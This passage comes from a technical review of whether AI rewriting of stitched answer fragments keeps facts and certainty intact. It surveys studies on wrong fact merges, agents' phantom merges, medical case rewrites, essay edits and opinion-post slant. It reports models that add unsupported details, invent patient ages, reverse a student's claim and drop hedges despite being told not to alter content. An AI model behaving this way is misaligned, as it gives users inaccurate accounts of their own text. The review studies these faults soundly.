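The same system made no errors of either kind on E2E, probably because every fact there has the same subject. If a detail ends up in the wrong sentence, it still describes the same restaurant. WebNLG facts often form chains, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next, so a detail can end up attached to the wrong subject. One input included the facts that the Alfa Romeo 164 was assembled in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome, and all the two-stage and three-stage systems wrote that the car was assembled in Rome. A long answer about a town, its bridge and its ferry is more like WebNLG than E2E.

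Pronouns caused false relations too. In another set of facts, the Argentine politician Alberto Teisaire was in office while Juan Perón was president, and Perón belonged to the Labour Party. Four of the six systems wrote about Teisaire's career and continued with "He belongs to the Labour Party", which wrongly attributes Perón's party to Teisaire. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a similar problem in texts that combine facts about different people as if they were one person. When the researchers checked each group of facts against the single person who matched it best, factuality scores fell by 8% to 16%. Checking the facts one at a time had missed the problem because each fact was true of somebody.

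When the rewriter also had to order the facts, hallucinations on WebNLG rose from 3 with the three-stage system to 28 with the one-stage system, both trained on the full data. One output placed Akron, Ohio, in "the U.S. state of Illinois". This is probably because the one-stage model has to choose the next fact, keep track of which ones it has used and join them smoothly, all at once. Consistent with this, the one-stage system repeated facts 79 times in 100 outputs on E2E, while the three-stage system never did. Filtering the training data reduced the one-stage system's hallucinations on WebNLG from 28 to 8.

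Ordering did not reduce wrong merges, however. With the full training data, the three-stage system made 39 and the one-stage system made 27. Ordering may even make them more likely, because it puts facts that look related next to each other. In the Alfa Romeo example, the ordering model placed the sentence about Rome directly after the one about assembly in Italy. The one-stage system with full training data kept those two facts in separate sentences and stated both correctly.

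Kasner and Dušek also used a looser standard than strict entailment. One of their examples of correct output describes Andrews County Airport. The source facts give the airport's height above sea level and the length of its runway, but the output gives the height as the runway's. Few readers would object, though under strict entailment this is an addition, so a stricter count could have been higher than 37.

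### Whether newer models still do this

Newer models make far fewer of these errors on short texts. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six language-technology experts checked 100 WebNLG examples. A version of BART trained for the task stated facts that the data didn't support in 40% of its outputs, compared with 5% for Llama 3.3, a much larger model given a prompt. These figures count all invented facts, not just those created by wrong merges. The researchers' own system, a set of rules that AI agents wrote as code, had no such errors, and the experts found its text hard to read or ungrammatical slightly less often than Llama's. So a text can be fluent without adding claims, at least when it covers only a few simple facts.

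Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, separately counted errors in which the people and things were right but the relation between them was wrong. Nine open-weight models turned sets of one to nine facts into a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. An AI judge found such errors in 0.7% to 1.3% of outputs from the largest models, 1.5% to 2.2% from medium-sized ones and 4.1% to 6.1% from small ones. A long answer with 20 passages of this size, each with an independent 1% chance of such an error, would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

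Unsupported additions may be replacing older kinds of error. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared models trained for the task with newer ones that only received a prompt. People checked one model of each type on the same 110 sets of facts. The two models were unfaithful about equally often, but the trained one tended to garble or omit facts, while the prompted one tended to elaborate on them without support. This result looks less favourable to prompted models than the comparison between BART and Llama, perhaps because the two teams used different models and standards. Both teams found that prompted models left out less.

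Such elaboration can be reasonable. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) defines an error called *circumstantial inference*, in which a summary contains a detail that the conversation suggests but never states. "The bridge ended the ferry" would fit this definition because it is a sensible guess, and might well be true, but no fragment entails it.

Results for longer texts are worse but harder to interpret. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) describes a system that extracts claims from Wikipedia articles in other languages and has a model work them into the English article. By an automatic measure, the source documents supported 87.8% of the claims in the finished articles. The shortfall could come from extraction, rewriting or the measure itself, so rewriting may account for only part of it.

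False relations may also be a small part of the problem in long texts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested summaries of book-length texts and found that 95% of faithfulness errors were content with no basis in the source. The other 5% misrepresented the source, and about half of those were wrong relations. However, an invented causal link between two real events could fall into either group, and a model condensing a whole book has more gaps to fill than one rewording a finished answer.

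In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) found a related fault in AI agents that look through several items and choose one. A *phantom merge* is a claim about the chosen item that the evidence about that item doesn't support, and that fits at least one of three patterns. Suppose a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket, and an agent finds two and recommends the first. The agent would show one pattern if it said the first jacket had the second's guarantee, another if it called the first jacket waterproof only because the shopper asked for that, and the third if it gave a price that conflicts with the one on the jacket's page.

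Zhu and colleagues tested four models on shopping and on customer service for retailers, airlines and telecoms companies. The share of runs with a phantom merge ranged from 0.4%, for Gemma 4 in retail customer service, to 54.1%, for Qwen3 in telecoms. Even successful runs often contained one. In shopping, 29.6% to 55.6% of them did, but the team had selected runs that involved many items, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

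Only the first pattern, in which one item gets another's details, closely resembles a false relation between fragments. In telecoms, it accounted for every phantom merge by Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, which had them in 54.1% and 27.4% of their runs, respectively. In shopping, it was much less common than claims that echoed the user's requirements. Gemma 4, the newest of the four models, had phantom merges of any kind in fewer than 5% of its runs in each customer-service setting.

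A fluency rewrite is in some ways easier than these agents' task, because the rewriter starts from a finished text and has to keep everything in it. The agents write an answer from a long record of searches and tool results, and they have to pick one item and ignore the details of those they rejected. The risk should be closest to the agents' when a stitched answer compares similar things, such as three jackets or three towns. Each fragment contains the same kinds of facts about a different subject, so a rewriter that groups the prices or populations together has to keep track of which jacket or town each one belongs to.

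## The case for restricting or avoiding the rewrite

A model told to make a whole answer flow is free to change any word, so it may alter any claim, even in sentences that already read well. Some designers therefore give the model less to rewrite, and others try to produce text that doesn't need rewriting.

### Editing only the joins

A stitched answer usually reads worst where one fragment ends and the next begins, so the smallest repair is to rewrite only those places. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Chain-of-Thought Compression for Financial Reasoning*, do this for a related problem. Their system shortens a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, by removing the less important parts. The text on either side of a gap may then no longer fit together, so the system repairs each gap as follows:

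1. It takes the last 15 tokens before the gap and the first 15 after it.
2. A small model writes a smoother version of those 30 tokens.
3. The system compares the new version with the old one. If they differ too much, it discards the new version and joins the original text with a stock linking phrase.

In a report with ten sections of 500 tokens each, this method would allow changes to 270 of the 5,000 tokens, or about 5%, and keep the rest word for word.

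Rewriting fewer claims should introduce fewer errors. Suppose an answer has four fragments of five claims each, and the model gets 1.4% of the claims it rewrites wrong, the lower of the two rates estimated earlier for merging. A full rewrite then has about a 25% chance of introducing at least one error. If the model rewrites only the six claims next to the three joins, the chance falls to about 8%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a model is most likely to invent a connection at the joins. Restricting the rewrite also helps only when the fragments are long. The four about the town are so short that the 15-token windows would cover almost all of their text.

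To discourage new content, the small model has a *copy mechanism*. For each word it writes, it computes a number λ between 0 and 1, and the probability of writing the word *w* is:

P(*w*) = λ · P_gen(*w*) + (1 − λ) · P_copy(*w*)

P_gen is the model's ordinary prediction over its whole vocabulary. P_copy gives probability only to words in the 30-token window. If P_gen gives "because" a 50% chance, the word isn't in the window, and λ is 0.2, the chance of writing "because" falls to 10%.

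But a rewrite can introduce a false relation without adding new words. "The bridge stopped running in 2020" uses only words from the third and fourth fragments. The similarity check may also miss such errors. It turns each version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Texts that share most of their words tend to have similar vectors, so replacing "after" with "because" may barely change the score. Even the stock phrase could imply a cause.

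Wu and colleagues trained the small model on correct chains of thought with parts removed at random, so the text on both sides of a gap belonged to one argument. Separately written fragments may have no such connection, and a model trained this way might add one anyway.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, removing the step that rewrites the joins lowered accuracy on a set of financial questions from 91% to 90%. A score for how well the logical links survived fell from 0.867 to 0.791. The smoother joins therefore helped a little, but the reader was another model, which got five attempts at each question. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the rewriting changed a fact. There is also reason for some caution about their figures, because the paper's printed conclusion describes a fraud-detection system instead.

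Supporters of a full rewrite can reply that many faults are far from the joins. If three sections each explain why the topic matters, editing only the joins leaves all three explanations in place. Nor can such editing move a paragraph that comes too early. One compromise is to let the model delete and move whole sentences anywhere but write new words only at the joins. Deleting a sentence could still lose a more precise figure, and moving one could separate a pronoun from the phrase it refers to.

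Restricted editing also had a practical drawback that matters less now. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recalls that many models were bad at editing code in 2024. Developers got more reliable results by having a small model rewrite an entire file from a description of the changes than by asking a large model for a list of exact edits. The small model still made wrong edits when the description was slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on an edit and make it in one action.

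### Fixed wording for exact values

Where exact values matter, a program can assemble the text by rule. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) take questions from existing tests and spread each one over a conversation in which a simulated user adds and corrects details. By the last message, the details must match the original question, because the researchers mark the final answer against the original answer key. A single wrong number could make the key useless, so by default a program joins stored statements and puts a stock phrase in front, such as "One more thing" for a new detail.

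These phrases are safe because the program planned the conversation, so it has a record of whether each message adds a detail or corrects one. A program that joins fragments usually has no record of how they relate, so it can safely use only phrases that imply almost nothing, unless the writers of the fragments also record the relations they find in their sources.

For their web-search tests, Tack and colleagues had a model reword the rule-based messages to make them more natural. A program then checked that the new wording kept the numbers, names and other critical terms. If any were missing, the model tried again with a list of the missing terms. If it failed a second time, the system used the rule-based message.

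Other changes can still get through, as in the paper's example of a rewording. In the original message, a hexagon divides into eight equilateral triangles, and *one* of them has a perimeter of 21 inches. The reworded message keeps both numbers but gives 21 inches as the perimeter of *each* triangle. It also adds that the user "had two numbers swapped", which isn't in the original.

Templates restrict the wording even more. A template is a sentence with blanks that a program fills from a database, such as "[name] is a [food] restaurant". In *TempLM*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022) used BART-base, the same small model Kasner and Dušek used, to create about 470 templates for the E2E restaurant data. They then tried 54 unfamiliar combinations, such as a McDonald's in Central Park that serves German food. When BART wrote freely, 83% of its descriptions were unfaithful, including one that called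 Central Park a restaurant. The templates produced no unfaithful descriptions.

A current model would probably do much better than BART, but templates also have the advantage that people can read all 470 of them before the system goes into use. Nobody could read everything a model might write. The loss of fluency was modest. On ordinary restaurant data, the templates scored 61.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 66.2 for BART.

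The greater limitation of templates is that they need the same fields in every input. Restaurants have names, prices and locations, but the fragments about the town have no common structure. A stitched answer could still use fixed wording for its prices, dates or measurements and leave the rest to a model. This would protect the values but not the relations between them.

### Writing the sections in order

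A model given the earlier sections can avoid repeating them and can begin its own section in a way that fits, which leaves less to smooth afterwards. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes illustrated research reports one section at a time. The writer receives the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the earlier sections, but not their full text. A final polishing step removes duplicate references and renumbers the references and figures, without rewriting the prose.

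Ma and colleagues did not test the effect of writing in order separately from the rest of the system. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the system scored 76.2 out of 100 for avoiding contradictions, lower than the 84.0 the same model scored with plain web search. The researchers suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. The summaries may also contribute, because a writer can't match a figure that the summary leaves out.

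Writing every section in sequence is slow and often unnecessary. In *RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model first plans which sections of an encyclopedia article depend on which others. The system writes a section only after the ones it depends on, and it can write sections that don't depend on each other at the same time. The plan for an article on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has 11 sections. The system has to write the background, development and algorithm sections first, one after another, but it can then write the sections on predictions and competitions at the same time. Continuing this way, it finishes the article in seven rounds instead of 11.

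Gu and colleagues compared this method with writing all the sections in parallel, using GPT-4o on 100 topics:

| | Dependency order | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation, out of 5 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Claims per article | 448 | 365 |
| Claims that an automatic checker found correct | 48.8% | 45.0% |

The parallel articles were less consistent in style and repeated more, because each section tried to cover several aspects of the topic by itself. But the difference in organisation is small, and it was scored by a model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.51). The share of correct claims rose with the plan, but the articles were also longer. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 229 claims per article that failed the check with the plan and 201 without it. So planning the order seems to improve an article, but the article still needs checking.

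The extra time depends on how many steps in the plan must run one after another. The AlphaFold article needs seven rounds, while a fully parallel system needs one. Most plans had shorter chains, and the longest chain in a plan averaged fewer than four steps for each of the three models tested. RAPID took 127 seconds per article, compared with 163 for STORM, an earlier article-writing system, mainly because RAPID gathered information faster. Gu and colleagues did not report a time for RAPID without the plan. In the rare cases when a model fails to produce a usable plan, RAPID goes back to writing in parallel.

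Supporters of a full rewrite can also object that writing sections in order can make an answer more consistent but still leave it wrong, because a writer who relies on earlier sections inherits their mistakes. If the first section about the town wrongly has the bridge opening in 2017, a later section may place the whole population rise after the opening. Separate writers might have given two different dates, and a reader could at least have noticed the contradiction.

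### One writer, working from notes

Another way to avoid joining finished sections is to divide up the research but give all the writing to one model. Lance Martin (2025), who built LangChain's research system, recalls trying parallel writing twice before giving it up. His first version, from late 2024, planned a list of sections, researched and wrote them in parallel, and then combined them. His second version let the agents search more flexibly, but each still wrote its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. He then had one model write the whole report from the collected research as a final step.

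The second failure is useful evidence because the problem remained after Martin changed how the system did its research but kept the parallel writing. The final version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, placing in the top ten. He doesn't give scores for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Yan explains why separate writers clash even when they share the same instructions. If one agent builds the background of a simple video game and another builds the bird that flies through it, each has to make choices that the instructions don't cover, so the bird and the background can end up in different visual styles. Writers of report sections make similar choices about terms, emphasis and what to assume the reader knows. Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), he reported that systems with many agents had begun to work well at Cognition,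 but mostly when only one agent did the writing and the others were limited to tasks such as planning, advising or reviewing. His evidence comes from software, where conflicting choices can break a program, so the harm may be smaller in a report.

The research can still run in parallel. LangChain found that a single agent gave worse answers when a question covered several topics, such as a comparison of three companies, because its context filled with material about all three. It also searched less deeply on each topic. In the current design, each research agent therefore handles one topic and writes a detailed, cited answer to its own question. The final writer receives the original brief and all the answers. An example research agent in LangChain's documentation also writes one final report after its research agents have finished.

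This design resembles a fluency rewrite because the "notes" are themselves separately written pieces of prose. The final writer has more freedom than a rewriter to choose what to include and how to organise it, so it can leave out an irrelevant finding instead of inventing a link to it. But it can still invent a link, such as writing that the bridge ended the ferry, and it may drop a finding that matters. Its input also lacks anything the research agents left out of their answers. Neither Martin nor LangChain compared the finished reports with the notes to count invented links or dropped findings.

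A single writer also needs a context window large enough for all the material. For very long tasks, Yan suggests using another model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions, though he warns that this is hard to get right. This compression is itself a rewrite, and it can lose or distort claims before the writer receives them. Fully rewriting a long answer is limited by length too, because the model has to produce the whole text again. Gu and colleagues note that limits on output length make a long article harder to repair after it is written.

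### Leaving the answer as a list

The most cautious option is to show the fragments as a list, as Rehman and Yeh's system does with the claims that pass its filter. No model rewrites the text, so rewriting can't introduce errors. A list suits separate facts or a product comparison, but it works badly for a letter or for an argument in which each step relies on the one before.

Each item also has to make sense by itself. Some rules in Tack and colleagues' prompt for splitting a question into separate conditions would help here. The model must repeat the necessary context instead of using phrases such as "that same person" and "in the same city". It should keep closely related facts in one item, and put any relation of time or cause inside the item where a reader needs it. In a stitched answer, if a source explains why the ferry closed, the explanation should be in the fragment about the ferry.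 This makes the answer more repetitive, since every item has to name its subject again.

A list also can't stop readers from guessing that the bridge put the ferry out of business. Supporters of a full rewrite can argue that disjointed text makes such guesses more likely, because readers have to work out the connections for themselves.

A reader who guesses from the list that the bridge ended the ferry can go back and see that no item gives a cause, but a rewrite that includes "the bridge ended the ferry" presents the guess as fact. The clearest way to prevent the guess would be to add that the sources don't explain the closure, but a fluency rewrite can't add that either, because none of the fragments contains it.

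## Whether models obey an instruction not to add or alter information

A fluency rewrite is safe only if the prompt forbids the changes that matter and the model obeys it. Prompts differ widely in what they forbid. Most experiments on whether models obey use text that people wrote, or accounts written in a person's voice, so their results don't apply directly to stitched-together fragments of AI answers.

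### What the instructions rule out

Mohri and Hashimoto tell the model that merges the text to use only the facts provided. For maths answers, it must also include every step and add no reasoning of its own. Other prompts give more general instructions to preserve content. To test software that detects AI writing, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, asked models to improve the readability, coherence and flow of human writing while making sure that "the core content remains unchanged". Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked a model to reword claims from scientific papers without altering the factual content, making only "purely stylistic and decorative" changes.

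*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) has the most detailed instruction. Its prompt asks models to turn a patient's own account into a standard medical case description. It lists what to keep "exactly and completely", including every number and every symptom with its timing, and what to drop, such as money worries and metaphors. It also tells the model not to "add, infer or interpret anything" that isn't in the account.

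The table compares these wordings. "Unclear" means that the answer depends on how the model reads a word such as "facts" or "content".

| Instruction | Addition | Omission | False relation | Certainty shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the facts provided | Banned | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Include every step and add no reasoning | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Keep the core content unchanged | Banned for core points | Banned for core points | Unclear | Unclear |
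| Do not alter the factual content | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Keep the listed facts completely; do not add, infer or interpret | Banned | Banned for listed facts | Banned | Unclear, except for ages |

The sentence "the ferry stopped running because the bridge had opened" joins two of the provided facts with a cause that no fragment states. The cause is an addition by the entailment test, but the prompt doesn't mention that test, and a model could treat "because" as a matter of wording rather than added information. Banning inference rules out the cause, since the model has to infer it.

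The term "core content" doesn't specify which details are core. The model might keep the 4% rise in the town's population but drop the word "about", or keep the year the bridge opened but drop the month.

None of these prompts includes an instruction to keep hedges such as "may". If a model is free to change the style, it could reasonably treat a hedge as part of the style. Singh and colleagues' prompt does protect one kind of uncertainty. If a patient gives only an approximate age, the model must state it as given.

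Bao and colleagues also used a restructuring prompt, which asks the model to rearrange paragraphs, sections or sentences to make the text clearer and more logical. This is much of what a stitched answer needs. The prompt sets no limit on changes to the content, though a human editor would probably assume one.

### Demands that conflict

Even a complete ban on additions can conflict with an instruction to make the text flow. When the fragments entail no useful connection, one instruction has to take priority, and none of the prompts above specifies which. A prompt could specify that an abrupt transition is better than an unsupported one.

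Wu and colleagues combined the same ban with different requests, which gives some idea of how much the request matters. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one of five requests: correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match the style of a particular conference, impress reviewers, or adopt a more cautious tone. Asking for a more cautious tone almost directly contradicts the ban, because softening a claim changes what it commits the writer to. In two further conditions, the model inserted a single word into the claim, either decorative, such as "noteworthy", or cautious, such as "approximately".

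Four researchers on the team then judged whether samples of rewrites from four of the seven conditions kept the original meaning. They didn't know which request had produced each rewrite.

| Request | Judgments that the meaning was the same |
|---|---|
| Insert one decorative word | 90.0% |
| Insert one cautious word | 84.5% |
| Adopt a more cautious tone | 78.1% |
| Impress reviewers | 74.5% |

Even when models were explicitly told not to add or alter information, the raters found a change of meaning in about one in five judgments. Rewriting to impress reviewers changed the meaning more often than inserting one decorative word, as we would expect if the request competes with the instruction. Each row is based on only about 100 judgments, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

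The two cautious conditions probably did worse than the table shows. Before sampling them, the team excluded rewrites that put a hedge just before a number, unit or comparison. This removed 26.3% of the cautious-tone rewrites and 22.9% of the cautious-word ones. Many of these would have failed, because the rating guidelines treat "approximately 20%" as a change from "20%". If all of them had failed, the shares that kept their meaning would fall to about 58% and 65%.

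The guidelines were also lenient in accepting a change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone. By the definitions used here, it is a certainty shift. The raters also differed in strictness, with one finding a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

Nobody rated the grammar and fluency requests, which are the closest to rewriting an AI answer for fluency, so the evidence on them is indirect. Eleven models judged whether a table or figure supported each claim, both before and after the claim was rewritten. After a fluency rewrite, between 3.2% and 16.8% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and on whether the evidence actually supported the claim. For grammar corrections, the range was 2.9% to 12.3%.

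These rates probably overstate the damage. Each verdict came from ten randomly sampled answers, so some would have changed on a second reading of the same text. Inserting one decorative word changed 3.0% to 12.8% of verdicts, though the raters usually thought the meaning was the same. The changes also went in both directions, and on average a fluency rewrite moved a model's probability of accepting a claim by about two percentage points or less in nearly every case. A cautious rewrite made all eleven models 2.4 to 9.0 points more likely to accept claims that the evidence contradicted.

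One claim in the paper gives the shares of participants in a health study who had finished primary school, drank alcohol and smoked. The fluency rewrite keeps every number and mostly swaps words, such as "Moreover" for "Additionally". The cautious rewrite puts "approximately", "about" and "roughly" before the three percentages, although the original gives exact figures and the prompt forbids factual changes. The version meant to impress reviewers opens with "Notably", similar to the "Most notably" that GPT-4 added to the biography of Sharad Kumar.

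This result is fairly encouraging for fluency rewrites, but each text was a single claim, so the test didn't cover cases where a smooth transition between claims would be inaccurate.

A request to be concise conflicts with keeping everything. Singh and colleagues asked for a "concise" case description that left out no clinical fact. Two of their three versions of each case were in a patient's voice, and the models cut these from averages of 261 and 301 words to 174 and 167. An AI judge found that they kept 84% and 81% of the clinical facts, not counting anything the prompt had told them to drop. When the case was already in a clinician's voice and averaged 117 words, they kept 96%. The patients' accounts were also harder to interpret, so concision may not explain the whole difference.

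A model asked to shorten a stitched answer can easily cut the hedges. Without its hedges, "One survey suggests that the bridge may have shortened commutes" becomes "The bridge shortened commutes", which is four words instead of ten. Cutting real repetition is harmless, but a prompt that asks only for concision doesn't limit the model to that.

### Edits to opinion writing

Many people ask for an edit without mentioning content and assume that a narrow request will produce a narrow change. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after feedback from an expert, which gave the team human revisions for comparison. The team gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku,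 and asked for five kinds of revision: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar, completion of an essay from its first paragraph, and expansion.

When asked to revise a student's writing for grammar, Claude changed its meaning in ways the corrections did not require. The student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude's version, America is not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's judgment and makes little sense, because it presents a reason to accept the cars as a reason to wait. Claude also removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

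In another example, the student had listed four objections to the cars, including the harm to other parts of the economy. During a general revision, GPT-5 mini replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation.

These are selected examples, and the team did not count how many essays contained a reversed or missing claim. They mainly compared *embeddings*, vectors that represent a text's meaning, like those used in the similarity check on rewritten joins. The models' revisions generally moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The team concluded that models alter what people mean, even when asked only to correct grammar.

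One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that embeddings mix meaning with style. Replacing "perks" with "benefits" and removing "I" can move the vector without changing a claim, while reversing a comparison changes the claim but may hardly move the vector. The shared direction could therefore partly reflect a shared style.

The other is the experts' feedback, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model asked to revise for grammar also had suggestions for changing the content. When the team withheld the feedback, the shift for grammar revisions fell to about a third of its size, from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. Much of the apparent disobedience may therefore have come from mixed instructions.

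The "minimal" revisions are also weaker evidence than their name suggests. The prompt in the paper's appendix asks the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, but not to change as little as possible. The results fit that wording. Without feedback, and using a different embedding model, the team measured these shifts:

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
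| Rewrite and keep to a similar word count | 0.347 | 0.240 |

The request to rewrite moved the essays about nine times as far with Gemini and five times as far with GPT-5 mini. With feedback, Claude even changed word choice more under the "minimal" prompt than under the general one. Models seem to respond to the scope of a request, though they sometimes exceed it. A fluency rewrite asks the model to reword the whole text, so it is closer to the "minimal" prompt than to the grammar one.

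Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot were 68.9% more likely to write a neutral essay than those who had no AI help. But chatbot users could ask for anything, including a complete essay, so this result provides little evidence about whether models obey a limit on editing.

A study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute did include such a limit. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to keep the user's voice and meaning. The models wrote social media posts from one-sentence arguments and revised posts that people had published on Twitter. Both tasks covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. For the existing posts, the models received one of three requests: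 improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version.

The team scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. When Gemma 3 12B rewrote the Twitter posts, the average shift on every topic was larger than chance would explain. The rewrites were more in favour of the topic than the originals, except on atheism, where they were more against it. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic had no clear shift.

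The main analysis measures changes in how strongly a view is expressed. It leaves out rewrites that changed sides, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view. The paper opens with an invented example of a view becoming stronger. A user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, and the polished version urges everyone to embrace it and promises that it will revolutionise education "for every student". The rewrite keeps the topic and the side but removes the hedge and makes a much broader claim.

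The scores come from classifiers that compare a text's embedding with those of typical posts for and against the topic, so style could affect them too. If the models only made every post more forceful, supportive posts would move towards 1 and opposing posts towards 0, and the shifts would tend to cancel out. The results instead show a consistent shift in one direction, so either the models slant the posts or their polished style happens to resemble one side's.

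Some of the evidence suggests that the edits reflect a slant in the models. Models tended to shift posts towards the opinions in their answers to direct questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. Adding a conservative viewpoint to the prompt weakened and even reversed the shift in favour of abortion. Atheism was an exception, because the models' direct answers were favourable to it but their edits shifted posts against it.

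A slant can also come from the prompt. In a separate test, Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. The feature's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline in the prompt, to provide insights that challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

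The paper also simulates how small shifts could spread as people on a social network influence one another. In some simulations, the average opinion moved up to 8.9 times as far as the edits alone would have moved it. A single rewritten answer wouldn't have this network effect, but the slant itself could matter when the fragments give opposing views. For example, if one fragment argues for nuclear energy and another against it, a rewrite could keep every argument and still make one side sound stronger.

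### Filling the gaps that a format leaves

Singh and colleagues' medical test is the strictest of these because its prompt bans additions, omissions and inference. They took 1,000 cases from medical exam questions and had a model retell each one three times, as a clinician, as a patient under financial strain, and as a patient who speaks in terms of family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then rewrote every account as a case description. Each model answered the exam question from its own rewrite, without access to the account.

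| | Clinician's voice | Financial strain | Family and tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts kept | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| Clinically relevant additions per rewrite | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Rewrites with a vital sign, lab value or dose missing from the account | 8% | 29% | 19% |

The top two rows come from a single AI judge, and no clinician checked its decisions. The bottom row comes from an automatic search for numbers and covers the 11 models that could reliably do the task.

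Many of the additions were details that case descriptions normally contain. Such descriptions usually open with the patient's age, and 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts gave a numerical age that the account did not. About half of the accounts already gave a numerical age, so the rate among the rest was probably much higher. Half of the added ages were wrong by eight years or more. The models also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" when the patient had not mentioned allergies.

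These results weaken the argument that a rewrite is safe because it requires no recall. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, which suggests that some models were recalling the published case. When a text lacks a fact that its format usually includes, the model may add one even though nobody asked for it. A biography usually gives a date of birth, and a history usually explains why things changed. If a paragraph about the town reports the end of its ferry service without explaining it, a model might supply a reason.

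Rewriting still helped overall, raising the 11 models' average accuracy on the patients' accounts from 54.7% to 58.6%. The models handled a standard description better than a patient's own words, and prose kept more of the facts than a form with fixed fields, which kept 72% to 80%. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by 1.0 percentage point, so the gain would probably have been larger if the models had followed the instruction not to add information. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's account visible to the clinician and limiting the rewrite to values that appear in that account.

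Models given the same prompt varied greatly in how well they obeyed it, so a prompt that works with one model may not work with another. Gemma 3 12B invented details in 5% of its rewrites of patients' accounts, and Ministral 8B in 39%. The twelfth model, a version of Llama 3 trained further on medicine, mostly failed to produce usable rewrites.

### From human prose to fragments

Fragments should be easier to rewrite than most of these texts. A model wrote them, so another model has less reason to change their style, and they have no personal voice to lose. The closest match is the set of accounts in a clinician's voice from Singh and colleagues' study, since a model had written them in roughly the style the rewrite called for. The models that rewrote them kept nearly all the facts but still made an average of 0.7 clinically relevant additions per rewrite, in texts that averaged only 117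 words. These models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better.

Stitched answers are also harder to edit because their fragments mostly lack connections between points, whereas an essay has its author's connections, which an editor can keep. A model therefore has more need to invent connections in a stitched answer than in an essay or a single claim, and none of these studies counted false connections separately. The low rate of damage from fluency requests on single claims may not hold for a whole stitched answer.

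Systems that write in pieces also have a counterpart to the expert feedback on the essays. A rewriter may receive the user's question, the outline or the research notes along with the fragments, and each can suggest content that the fragments lack. For example, the question "How has the new bridge changed the town?" implies that the bridge changed something, so a model answering it might credit the bridge with the population growth and the end of the ferry. Leaving the question out of the rewriting prompt would remove that suggestion but make it harder for the model to judge which points deserve the most prominence.

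## Whether a rewrite keeps the original degree of certainty

Changing how certain a claim sounds can change what a reader should do, even when every name and number stays the same. "The drug may cause liver damage" is a reason to run more tests, but if a rewrite drops "may", the sentence may be a reason to stop prescribing the drug. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that in hospital notes, a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

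The direction of a shift in certainty matters as well as its frequency, because readers may act on weak evidence if a claim is overstated or ignore strong evidence if it is understated. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of both frequency and direction.

### Comparing two texts for certainty

Belem and colleagues define *certainty distortion* as the share of rewrites that express a different degree of certainty from their source. Suppose every text has a certainty *c* between 0 and 1. The shift is then:

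δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

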